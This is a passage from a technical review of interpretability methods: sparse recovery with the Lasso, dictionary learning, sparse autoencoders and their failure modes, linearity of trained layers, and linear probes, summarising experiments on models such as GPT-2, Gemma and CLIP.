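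Nikolaou and colleagues prove injectivity, but their theorem gives no lower bound on the distance between two prompts' activations, so rounding can make them identical. GPT-2 small accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are about $10^{4814}$ full-length prompts. Its activation vector has 768 entries, which allows at most $10^{3699}$ different vectors at 16 bits per entry. Some long prompts must therefore share exactly the same vector at the last position. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers. A search through billions of random pairs has practically no chance of finding such a collision.

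SIPIT avoids this problem because it has a vector for every position and only has to distinguish between single tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that it tolerates noise up to half the smallest distance between the vectors of two candidate tokens after the same prefix. This distance depends on the prefix and the model, so one has to measure it. They leave efficient recovery from only the last position's vector to future work.

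The only reassurance injectivity offers for L1 methods is that if the Lasso fails to recover a prompt from a transformer's activations, the information is probably still there and the failure comes from the linear approximation or the solver.

### Decoders that write text

All the methods so far recover the input. They cannot test which concepts a layer represents, because that would require a function that turns a list of concepts into activations, and nobody has one. But researchers can train an approximation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) do this with two language models. One writes a short description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

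Both begin as copies of the model under study. Because an untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation vector, they first learn from summaries of the text that led up to each vector. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writer for descriptions that let the other model reconstruct the vector accurately. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the sparse code. It needs neither a fixed list of concepts nor a linear map from concepts to activations.

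The reconstructions explain 60–80% of the variance but, as with sparse autoencoders, this does not show that the descriptions are right. The two models could, for instance, have developed a code that only they can interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

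Many of the claims the descriptions make about the input are still false. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

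These checks are possible because the input text is available for comparison. Claims about what a model is planning can't be checked this way, so the best evidence for them comes from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt the activation vector. They then added the resulting change to the model's activations, which altered the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured, though incompletely, something the model used.

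Researchers still develop linear readouts. The J-lens, another Anthropic method, reads concepts from a layer using Jacobians averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by grouping similar activations, computing a Jacobian for each group and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it identified intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the plain average. They describe the work as preliminary.

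In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research that could help AI safety within about 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their activations directly has become more urgent. Text descriptions of activations are one way to do this, but they often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using them to form hypotheses and testing those with other methods.

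## Choosing or learning the dictionary for a trained model

We need a dictionary $A$ to run the Lasso on a trained model's activations. For the random networks in the earlier sections, we took the dictionary from the weights. The weights of a trained language model contain a direction for every token, but none labelled "tax law" or "sarcasm". To recover concepts, a researcher can settle for using the token directions, compute a direction for each named concept on a list, or learn the columns of $A$ from the activations themselves.

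### Token directions from the model's weights

A language model's embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, and its unembedding matrix turns the last activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Either matrix can serve as the dictionary $A$. Each column is already labeled with a token, and no further training is needed. Residual connections carry token embeddings forward, so later layers may still contain traces of them.

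*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses the unembedding vectors as a dictionary to describe what individual attention heads add to the residual stream. Its solver is a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that picks one short list of columns for many activation vectors at once. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens, which is a single step of matching pursuit. A second step would first subtract the top token's contribution, so a token that scored well only because its vector resembles the top token's would drop down the list.

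These directions fit some layers better than others. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that the basis of the residual stream is not fixed across layers. A refinement called the tuned lens therefore learns a separate linear correction for each layer. A vocabulary also lacks tokens for many concepts. The unembedding direction for "Paris" indicates whether the model will write "Paris" next, not whether the text is about Paris.

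### Directions for named concepts

OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The text encoder's vector for any word can therefore serve as a dictionary column for images. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary by encoding the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. They then fitted each image's 512-dimensional vector with a non-negative Lasso, tuned to leave 5 to 20 concepts.

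CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate cones, so non-negative combinations of text vectors cannot reproduce the image vectors. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtracted the average image vector from each image vector and the average concept vector from each dictionary column, then rescaled the results to length 1. Without this step, all their measures of quality got worse.

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together guarantee a sparse explanation: each image contains few concepts, CLIP's vectors depend only on those concepts, this dependence is linear, and CLIP's image and text encoders agree. They do not claim that these conditions hold exactly, and the results suggest that the conditions do not. Classifying images from the reconstructed vectors was almost as accurate as using CLIP's own. Yet the reconstructions were often no closer to the original vectors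 than reconstructions built from 15,000 random directions. They attribute this to aspects of an image that the concepts leave out.

Words missing from the dictionary also cause errors. Many ImageNet classes are animals with long names, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names to the dictionary improved classification considerably. When the right column is missing, the Lasso approximates it with a combination of other columns. For example, it represented curly-coated retrievers, which are black dogs with tight curls, as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". A person can guess what this means, but the support is wrong because the picture contains no poodle.

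The best evidence that the columns represent the concepts they are named after comes from an intervention by Bhalla and colleagues. They set the "glasses" and "eyewear" coefficients to zero for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

### Learning the columns from activations

Most models have no text encoder that shares their activation space, and a list of names can only contain concepts that someone thought of. Dictionary learning instead estimates $A$ from many activation vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, along with a sparse code $x_i$ for each:

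$$\min_{A,\,x_1,\dots,x_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\tfrac12\|h_i-Ax_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|x_i\|_1\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|a_j\|_2\le1\ \text{for every column } j.$$

The classical method alternates between solving a separate Lasso problem for each activation vector, with $A$ fixed, and adjusting $A$ to reduce the reconstruction error, with the codes fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but optimizing $A$ and the codes jointly is not. Swapping two columns of $A$ along with their coefficients leaves the objective unchanged. If the joint problem were convex, the average of the original and swapped solutions would have an objective value no higher than theirs, but that average has two identical columns and usually fits badly.

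Even a perfect optimiser might return the wrong dictionary columns. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish identifying the codes from identifying the dictionary. If the dictionary $A$ is known and satisfies a condition such as RIP, each $h$ determines its sparse code. If $A$ is unknown, $AM$ and $M^{-1}x$ produce the same $h$ as $A$ and $x$ for every invertible matrix $M$. Sparsity excludes most choices of $M$, because $M^{-1}x$ is usually dense. Classical theorems show that if the data are sparse and varied enough, $A$ is determined up to reordering and rescaling of its columns.

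Features that usually occur together don't provide that variety. Suppose two features have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and always have strength 1 when present. Both are present in a share $p$ of the examples, and the rest are split evenly between one alone and the other alone. If we require exact reconstruction, only the L1 norm of the coefficients matters. With the true dictionary, the norm is 2 when both features are present and 1 when either is alone, which averages $1+p$. Now replace the second column with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The norm becomes 1.41 for both, 1 for the first alone and 2.41 for the second alone, which averages $1.71-0.29p$. When $p$ exceeds 0.55, this average is lower than the true dictionary's, so the objective favours a wrong dictionary.

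Requiring non-negative codes would rule out this mistake, because the wrong dictionary needs a negative coefficient to represent the second feature alone. But if the dictionary has room for a third column, adding $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ to the two true columns lowers the L1 penalty for every $p$ above zero, even with non-negative codes. Nobody knows the true number of features in a real model, so a learned dictionary may well contain columns for common combinations of features.

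*VASAE* (2026) learns a dictionary using an extra training term that ties the columns to the model's fixed token embeddings. The columns can still move to fit the activations, but the embeddings provide names for them.

### Sparse autoencoders as a one-pass Lasso

Solving a Lasso problem for every activation vector is slow, so most researchers now train a sparse autoencoder instead. Its decoder is the dictionary, which reconstructs $h$ as $A\hat x+b$. Its encoder predicts the code in one pass:

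$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(E^\top(h-b)+c\big),$$

where training sets the encoder weights $E$ and biases $c$ along with $A$ and $b$. The original version minimises the same cost as dictionary learning, except that every code must come from this formula. Variants replace the ReLU. The Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries and needs no penalty, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.

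After subtracting $b$ from $h$, one iteration of non-negative ISTA starting from zero gives $\max(\eta A^\top h-\eta\lambda,\,0)$, which is the encoder formula with $E=\eta A$ and every bias equal to $-\eta\lambda$. A sparse autoencoder is therefore like a Lasso solver that stops after one iteration, but with weights trained to get the most out of that iteration. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work is done once, in training, instead of for each new input. For Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 columns, one encoder pass takes about 38 million multiplications, compared with roughly 8 to 23 billion for 100 to 300 iterations of FISTA.

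Training a one-pass encoder cannot fully replace the missing iterations. In the three-column example, with $a_3=(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$, basis pursuit recovers any single active feature, but a one-pass encoder can't do this for every strength. The encoder vector $e$ for the third feature must give no output for $a_1$ alone or $a_2$ alone, at any strength. This requires $e^\top a_1\le0$, $e^\top a_2\le0$ and a bias that is not positive. But then $e^\top a_3\le0$ too, so the encoder never detects the third feature.

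*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder always fails on some $k$-sparse inputs when $n>d$ and $k\ge2$. The proof is short for non-negative features and no biases. Let $B=E^\top A$, where $B_{ij}$ is the response of encoder unit $i$ to feature $j$. When feature $i$ is active alone, unit $i$ must output its true strength, so $B_{ii}=1$. When feature $j$ is also active, unit $i$'s output must stay the same, so $B_{ij}=0$. Hence $B$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $A$ has only $d$ rows, so the rank of $B$ is at most $d$, which contradicts $n>d$.

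This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. A one-pass encoder may still do well on most inputs from a particular distribution, and the argument does not apply to encoders with more layers. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much recovery suffers in practice.

O'Neill and colleagues tested recovery methods on 16 artificial features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They matched each true feature to a learned one, then scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered entries. Even with the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and optimising each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others.

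The ranking changed on a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries, each with 16,896 columns, on activations from GPT-2 small. They asked GPT-4o to explain 500 features from each, then tested whether a second copy of GPT-4o could use the explanations to predict which texts activated the feature. The median score was 0.83 with the hidden-layer encoder, but only around 0.6 with both the ordinary encoder and per-sample optimisation. Per-sample optimisation is the more exact solver, but it did not give more interpretable features in this test. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned it well enough.

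### Features that shrink or vanish

The Lasso shrinks coefficients because of its penalty. Sparse autoencoders can shrink features even without one, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show. They study an autoencoder with no penalty or biases that uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. If the true columns that share dimensions form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or the corners of a polygon, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error. The recovered code is then

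$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top Ax).$$

When two columns have a negative inner product, each active feature reduces the other's reading. In one of their examples, the first feature has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. The input $(0.5,\,1.0,\,0.8)$ gives the readings $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0)$, so the second feature, which was the strongest, now reads lower than the first, and the third reads zero.

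No sparse solver could have recovered this input, because opposite features cancel in $h$ itself. In their other example, three columns point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, so each pair has an inner product of $-0.5$. If we change the input to $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$, the one-pass encoder returns $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$ and loses the second feature. Non-negative L1 minimisation recovers the input exactly, so the activations do contain the information that the encoder fails to extract.

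Both effects disappear when only one feature is active, since nothing interferes with it. Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity. For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix many features, which made the learned features more interpretable in their experiments. Top-K autoencoders avoid the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty because they don't use one, but dropping the penalty does not by itself remove the interference.

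### Planted concepts and unseen combinations

A one-pass encoder can also learn to rely on which features occurred together in its training data. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues created activations by mixing $n$ known concepts through a random matrix into fewer dimensions. Usually 10 concepts were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Whenever the first concept was active, all the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Every concept appeared in training, but the test combinations did not. One task was to predict from the recovered code whether the first concept was stronger than 0.5.

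FISTA with the true dictionary succeeded at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The correlation score was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and a classifier trained on the codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations. So the activations contained enough information for a standard L1 solver to recover the sparse inputs.

Results were much worse with learned dictionaries. Classical dictionary learning with FISTA did well up to about 500 concepts, where its codes gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. But its correlation score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. The score was about equally low on familiar and new combinations, so the new combinations did not cause the drop. Sparse autoencoders had a persistent gap between familiar and new combinations, and their codes were no better for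 the task than the raw activations.

Too little data may partly explain the failure at 10,000 concepts. With only 5,000 training examples, each concept was active about five times. With 100 concepts, classical learning scored only about 0.5 on 100 examples, or ten occurrences per concept, and about 0.98 on 1,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test whether more data would also improve the larger dictionaries, but they showed that it does not improve sparse autoencoders with 100 concepts. Up to 100,000 examples, the ReLU and Top-K versions stayed around 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU version fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

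### Dictionary or encoder?

A sparse autoencoder might fail because its dictionary columns are wrong or because its encoder uses them badly. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. Recovery mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, as before, which suggests that the encoder was not the main problem. Classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95, except with very large dictionaries.

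The size of the effect depends somewhat on $\lambda$. With 5,000 concepts and the best penalty, FISTA raised the score of some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4. The true dictionary gave about 0.95, so switching to FISTA closed only about a fifth of the gap.

The learned columns pointed in the wrong directions, though their lengths were right. With 5,000 concepts, their average cosine similarity to the true columns was about 0.2 to 0.35 for both autoencoders and classical dictionary learning. The resulting supports were almost entirely wrong. For example, the ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 features per input, of which about one was correct.

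Top-K autoencoders were an exception at small sizes. With 100 concepts, their columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. Classical learning that started from them reached a score of 0.94 within 5 rounds, compared with about 50 from a random start. With 5,000 or more concepts, this advantage disappeared.

The encoder can also cause recovery to fail. In a small test with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on two of the three possible pairs of concepts. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect for those two pairs, but the encoder assigned every example of the third pair to one of the pairs it had seen. A more powerful encoder can therefore fit the training combinations better and still fail on new ones, whereas a per-sample solver with the right dictionary doesn't depend on which combinations appeared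 in training.

### A test on Gemma-2-2B

The true concepts in a real model are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only test how useful the codes were. They learned dictionaries with 16,384 columns from the layer 12 activations of Gemma-2-2B, then trained classifiers on eight text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. Mean accuracy was 95.79% with codes from classical dictionary learning, 95.62% with the raw activations and 94.63% with codes from a Top-K autoencoder.

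Classical learning beat the raw activations by 0.17 points, or 17 texts in 10,000, and did better on six of the eight datasets. The margin was also 0.17 points on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. It is hard to justify running 200 iterations of FISTA on every activation vector for so small a gain. The autoencoder trailed classical learning by more, about one point, and did worse on all eight datasets.

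The training and test texts come from the same distribution, so this test does not show whether the codes would still work on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. High accuracy also does not show that the columns are the right ones, because a classifier can combine thousands of wrong features into a correct answer, much as it can with raw neurons.

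### Encoders that iterate

Some encoders run a few steps of a sparse solver, rather than one pass or hundreds of iterations, and train the dictionary by backpropagating through those steps. The oldest, LISTA, turns each ISTA iteration into a network layer with its own trained weights, and needs about 10 to 20 layers to match FISTA. Two recent designs use the greedy and hard-thresholding solvers instead of ISTA.

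*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an autoencoder whose encoder is matching pursuit, which picks one column at a time. This suits concepts that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", because the first steps can capture the general concept and later steps the details. One test used 20 artificial concepts, including three parents with three children each. Ordinary autoencoders turned the children's directions towards their parents'. An autoencoder designed for hierarchies avoided this but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching-pursuit version recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations as long as siblings were not too similar.

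On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the other autoencoders with the same number of active features. Each step removes part of the residual, so adding steps never makes the reconstruction worse. A user can therefore choose the number of features after training, whereas a Top-K autoencoder's reconstruction can get worse when $k$ differs from its training value. But like matching pursuit, the encoder cannot drop a column it chose wrongly.

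Vompa's hard-thresholding autoencoder refines a Top-K encoder's guess by iterative hard thresholding, which chooses the support again at every iteration. The autoencoder learns its step sizes during training. Vompa compared it with the other designs on CLIP and on Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, using 32 active features. The table also gives the increase in each model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

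| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Increase in loss, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 iterations | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 iterations | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four iterations of hard thresholding halve the damage to the model, and matching pursuit does slightly better. On Qwen, hard thresholding does not help and more iterations make the results worse, but matching pursuit cuts the damage by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few of Qwen's coefficients being far larger than the rest, which matching pursuit can subtract before they distort the estimates of smaller features. All the encoders explain about 99.9% of Qwen's variance, so that measure would not have revealed the difference.

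## Testing whether a trained layer is linear enough

In the random networks described earlier, the share of $h$ that is linear in $x$ falls with every layer. Training might raise it again, because the last step of most networks is linear. A classifier multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix to get a score for each class, and a language model scores each possible next token the same way. The earlier layers must therefore put the information that determines these scores in a form that a matrix can extract.

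### Why training might make a layer linear

Zhou and Klindt prove a version of this idea for classifiers. They assume that a continuous, invertible function turns the concepts $x$ into the network's input, so the input determines $x$. They also assume that the correct label probabilities are a softmax of $W^*x$ for some matrix $W^*$, so the log of the ratio between any two labels' probabilities is linear in $x$. The network is assumed to be able to compute any continuous function $h(x)$, to which it applies a matrix $U$ and a softmax. Finally, they assume that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on unlimited data.

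Let $n'$ be the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting the average row from every row. This is the number of independent combinations of concepts that affect the labels. If the layer has at least $n'$ dimensions, the network can match the correct probabilities exactly, and at the lowest loss it does. The log ratios then match too. Writing $u_y$ and $w_y$ for the rows of $U$ and $W^*$ that belong to label $y$, we get, for every pair of labels,

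$$(u_y - u_{y'})^\top h(x) = (w_y - w_{y'})^\top x.$$

The right side is linear in $x$, so $h$ must be linear in every direction that the classifier uses to tell labels apart. Therefore $h = Ax + \nu(x)$, where $U\nu(x) = 0$. The term $\nu(x)$ can otherwise be any function, because it does not affect the output.

A linear layer with fewer than $n'$ dimensions is not optimal, apart from degenerate cases, because some change in the concepts would alter the correct probabilities but not $h$. Zhou and Klindt show that the network could lower its loss by making the map slightly nonlinear around some input. The only exception is a readout that gives every label the same score, and another linear layer would easily achieve a lower loss than that. The proof requires $x$ to vary over a solid region of space, which exactly $k$-sparse inputs do not fill, so this second result is only suggestive for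 them.

Whether a layer has enough dimensions therefore depends on the number of combinations that matter for the labels, not the number of concepts. If 16 concepts affect the labels through only 8 combinations, 8 dimensions are enough, and the layer is both linear and in superposition. The rank $n'$ is also less than the number of labels. ResNet-50, a common vision network, has 1,000 classes, so $n'$ is at most 999 and the 2,048 dimensions of its last layer are enough, however many concepts appear in photographs. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 50,257 possible next tokens. The theorem would cover it only if the correct next-token probabilities depended on the text through at most 768 combinations, and it is far from obvious that they do.

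Sparse recovery also carries over. Suppose the labels depend on $x$ only through $A^*x$, where $A^*$ has $n'$ rows. Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned $A$ has the same null space as $A^*$, and hence the same spark. The null space property also depends only on the null space, so if basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse $x$ from $A^*x$, it also recovers them from the learned layer. Using this result requires first projecting $h$ onto the row space of $U$, which removes $\nu(x)$. Tolerance to noise does not carry over, because two matrices with the same null space can stretch the remaining directions very differently.

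The theorem applies only to the layer that feeds the readout, while interpretability researchers mostly study middle layers. It also derives the layer's linearity from an assumed linearity in the labels. If a label depends on whether two concepts occur together, the argument implies that $h$ is linear in their product, but a dictionary with one column per concept has no column for that product.

### Experiments that support linearity

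Zhou and Klindt first tested the theorem with five concepts. A fixed nonlinear network scrambled the concepts, and a second network learned to sort the results into 100 classes using a five-dimensional layer. A linear fit between concepts and activations explained about 99.5% of the variance. In another experiment, with eight concepts and 64 classes, they compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one at several widths. The nonlinear encoder did better with 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, but both matched the correct probabilities almost exactly with 8 or 10. The theorem predicts this change at $n' = 8$.

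The next experiment tested recovery in superposition, with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions and up to 3 of them active. The Lasso recovered the concepts' strengths almost perfectly from $h$. Least squares explained only about half the variance, in line with the ratio of 8 dimensions to 16 concepts. When the algorithm also had to learn the dictionary, the correlation with the true concepts was about 0.86 for one active concept and markedly lower for two or three. However, the encoder was a single matrix, so it had to be linear. The experiment confirms that the Lasso works on such a layer, but doesn't show that training makes a deep network linear.

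The tests on real activations address a different question. If networks recover the same underlying concepts, a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing should have a counterpart in other networks. Zhou and Klindt scored neurons for interpretability and measured each one's highest correlation with any neuron in another network. The two scores were positively related for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks, and more weakly for three small language models. In two macaque monkeys, the correlations between the two scores were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Shared neurons are consistent with the theory, but they could also exist in networks that combine concepts nonlinearly.

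In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive predictions that researchers can test on larger models without knowing the true concepts. They assume that $h = Ax$ exactly, that $A$ never shrinks a sparse vector too much, and that the inputs cover every combination of $k$ features richly enough. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs. Under further conditions, they prove that an undersized sparse autoencoder will find the most common features first. A larger one should keep those features and add others.

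In one study, researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 columns on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with around 4,000 columns had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes, as earlier researchers had found, but came back at larger ones.

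This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries capture something stable, but weaker evidence that each stable column represents a single concept. If two inputs often occur together and their interaction always adds the same vector to $h$, as in the earlier small ReLU network, autoencoders of every size could learn that vector as a column.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to explain

If a layer's activation $h$ were a sparse sum of directions plus a little noise, a large enough dictionary should explain nearly all of it. In practice, the error seems to level off well above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted a linear regression that predicts this error, $h - (A\hat x + b)$, from $h$ itself, using about 247,000 activation vectors per model. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

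The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder. The table shows the split for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with about 60 active features. Each figure is a share of the variance of $h$, based on the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders of different sizes.

| Dictionary columns | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
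|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 19% | 6% | 12% |

Adding columns to the dictionary reduces the linear error, which presumably includes features that the smaller dictionaries lacked, but the nonlinear error stays the same size. The nonlinear error also seems to be different in kind. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The model still uses the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues added either error back to the reconstruction, the network's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that error.

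The 12% measures error that is not a linear function of $h$, which doesn't mean that 12% of $h$ is a nonlinear function of the concepts $x$. Even if a layer is perfectly linear, an autoencoder that drops all weak features makes an error that is nonlinear in $h$, because which features it drops depends on the input. A wrong dictionary can have the same effect. Replacing the encoder with a better solver barely reduced the nonlinear error, so the encoder is probably not the main cause. The other possible causes are the dictionary, the limit on active features and the layer itself.

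In their tests, a linear probe predicted the squared length of $h$ almost perfectly, which favours linearity. If $h$ is a sum of nearly orthogonal on-off features, its squared length is approximately the sum of the active features' squared lengths, which a linear probe can predict. Linear probing did notably worse on the nonlinear error.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A layer can also be linear without giving each concept a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a search for features that need more than one dimension, which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day is two days after Monday.

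Points on a circle still satisfy the linear equation. They have the form $\cos\theta\,a_1 + \sin\theta\,a_2$, so two columns can represent every day on the circle if the solver allows negative coefficients. But the coefficients are coordinates, not measures of how strongly a concept is present, which is why *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features of this kind "value-coding".

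A learned dictionary might instead contain seven columns spaced around the circle, one for each day. The solver would then recover Monday as a single active feature. But the circles also represent times between days, and non-negative L1 minimisation would decompose a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday into 0.55 of each, giving two active days where the model represents one time. This would mislead a researcher who read the result as a list of topics, but not one who knew about the circle.

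Hierarchies can break other assumptions even when the activation vector is a plain sum of dictionary columns. *From Flat to Hierarchical* defines a dictionary as conditionally orthogonal when columns from different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, while columns on the same level can overlap freely. "Animal" would be perpendicular to "dog", but "dog" and "wolf" might be close together. Such overlap violates the low coherence that many guarantees require. The features also don't occur independently, since "dog" never occurs without "animal".

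Some representations are not linear. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to copy sequences and found that the networks can store the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction. The columns for one token at two positions then point the same way and differ only in length. A sparse solver cannot tell them apart, but the network can because it reads the largest part first. This was a toy task, and it is unclear how often large models do anything similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats linearity as an approximation that is useful in some settings, not as a general law.

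### Errors when concepts combine

If overlapping directions interfere, a model should make more mistakes when it has to combine concepts whose directions overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this to predict which combinations a language model would get wrong, without running it on them. For a set $S$ of relevant directions, they measure

$$\max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\ j\ne i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|,$$

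which is a coherence measure restricted to the directions that matter for one question.

For example, to predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers take one activation vector from a question about the author and another from a question about George Orwell's birth year. Before measuring the angle between the two vectors, they subtract the average activation vector for each type of prompt, since otherwise the angle mostly reflects the prompt type. They only include questions where the model answers each part correctly on its own.

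When two-step questions were grouped by overlap, accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of $-0.855$ across groups for Llama-3.2-3B. The relationship was similarly strong in two other models. Overlap also predicted errors when models had to recall facts in different languages. Here it was measured between a fact's direction in English and a set of directions for the target language. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model stores facts in Chinese directly and doesn't need to combine the English fact with the target language. High-overlap commands were also harder for small transformers trained from scratch on artificial commands.

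The correlation is between group averages, so it overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single question. The errors also don't show that the layer is nonlinear. Lu and colleagues assume that the directions add up, and attribute the errors to later layers that cannot reliably separate them when there is noise. A sparse solver must also separate the directions despite noise, so the combinations that lead to errors in the model are also likely to be hard for the Lasso.

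### How well linear probes recover the input token

To measure how much of the input a linear method can recover at each layer, one can train a probe to identify the current token. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) did this for BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the activation vector stayed close to the token's original embedding. After that, looking up the nearest embedding worked less and less well, but a transformation trained on the same layer still recovered most tokens. A transformation trained on layer 1 was less accurate on later layers, falling below 70% at layers 11 and 12, because the network had changed how it represented the token.

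*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes probes for the current and previous tokens in language models. At the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens, these probes quickly lose accuracy in the early layers, as if the model had replaced the pieces with a single item. The effect is strong for some words, including "Reticulum."

In newer models, probe accuracy does not decline steadily with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a separate linear probe for every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then dropped again near the output. Performance on most semantic tasks was also poor in the middle layers, so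 the layers with the lowest probe accuracy did not represent meaning better.

Results also depend on which activations are probed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured how accurately probes identify a word regardless of its inflection. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.6–0.9 in the residual stream but only 0.2–0.4 on attention head outputs. A sparse solver that uses token embeddings as its dictionary should therefore work best on the early residual stream and worst on attention outputs.

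A layer can keep information about the token even where probe accuracy is low. The nonlinear searches described earlier recovered nearly all prompts from GPT-2's last layer, and the injectivity theorem covers every prompt. Probe accuracy also partly recovers in later layers, which suggests that the information was still there, since later layers can only use what earlier ones pass on. In the random networks, the linear share never rises. Training evidently makes the token harder to read linearly in the middle of the network and easier again afterwards.

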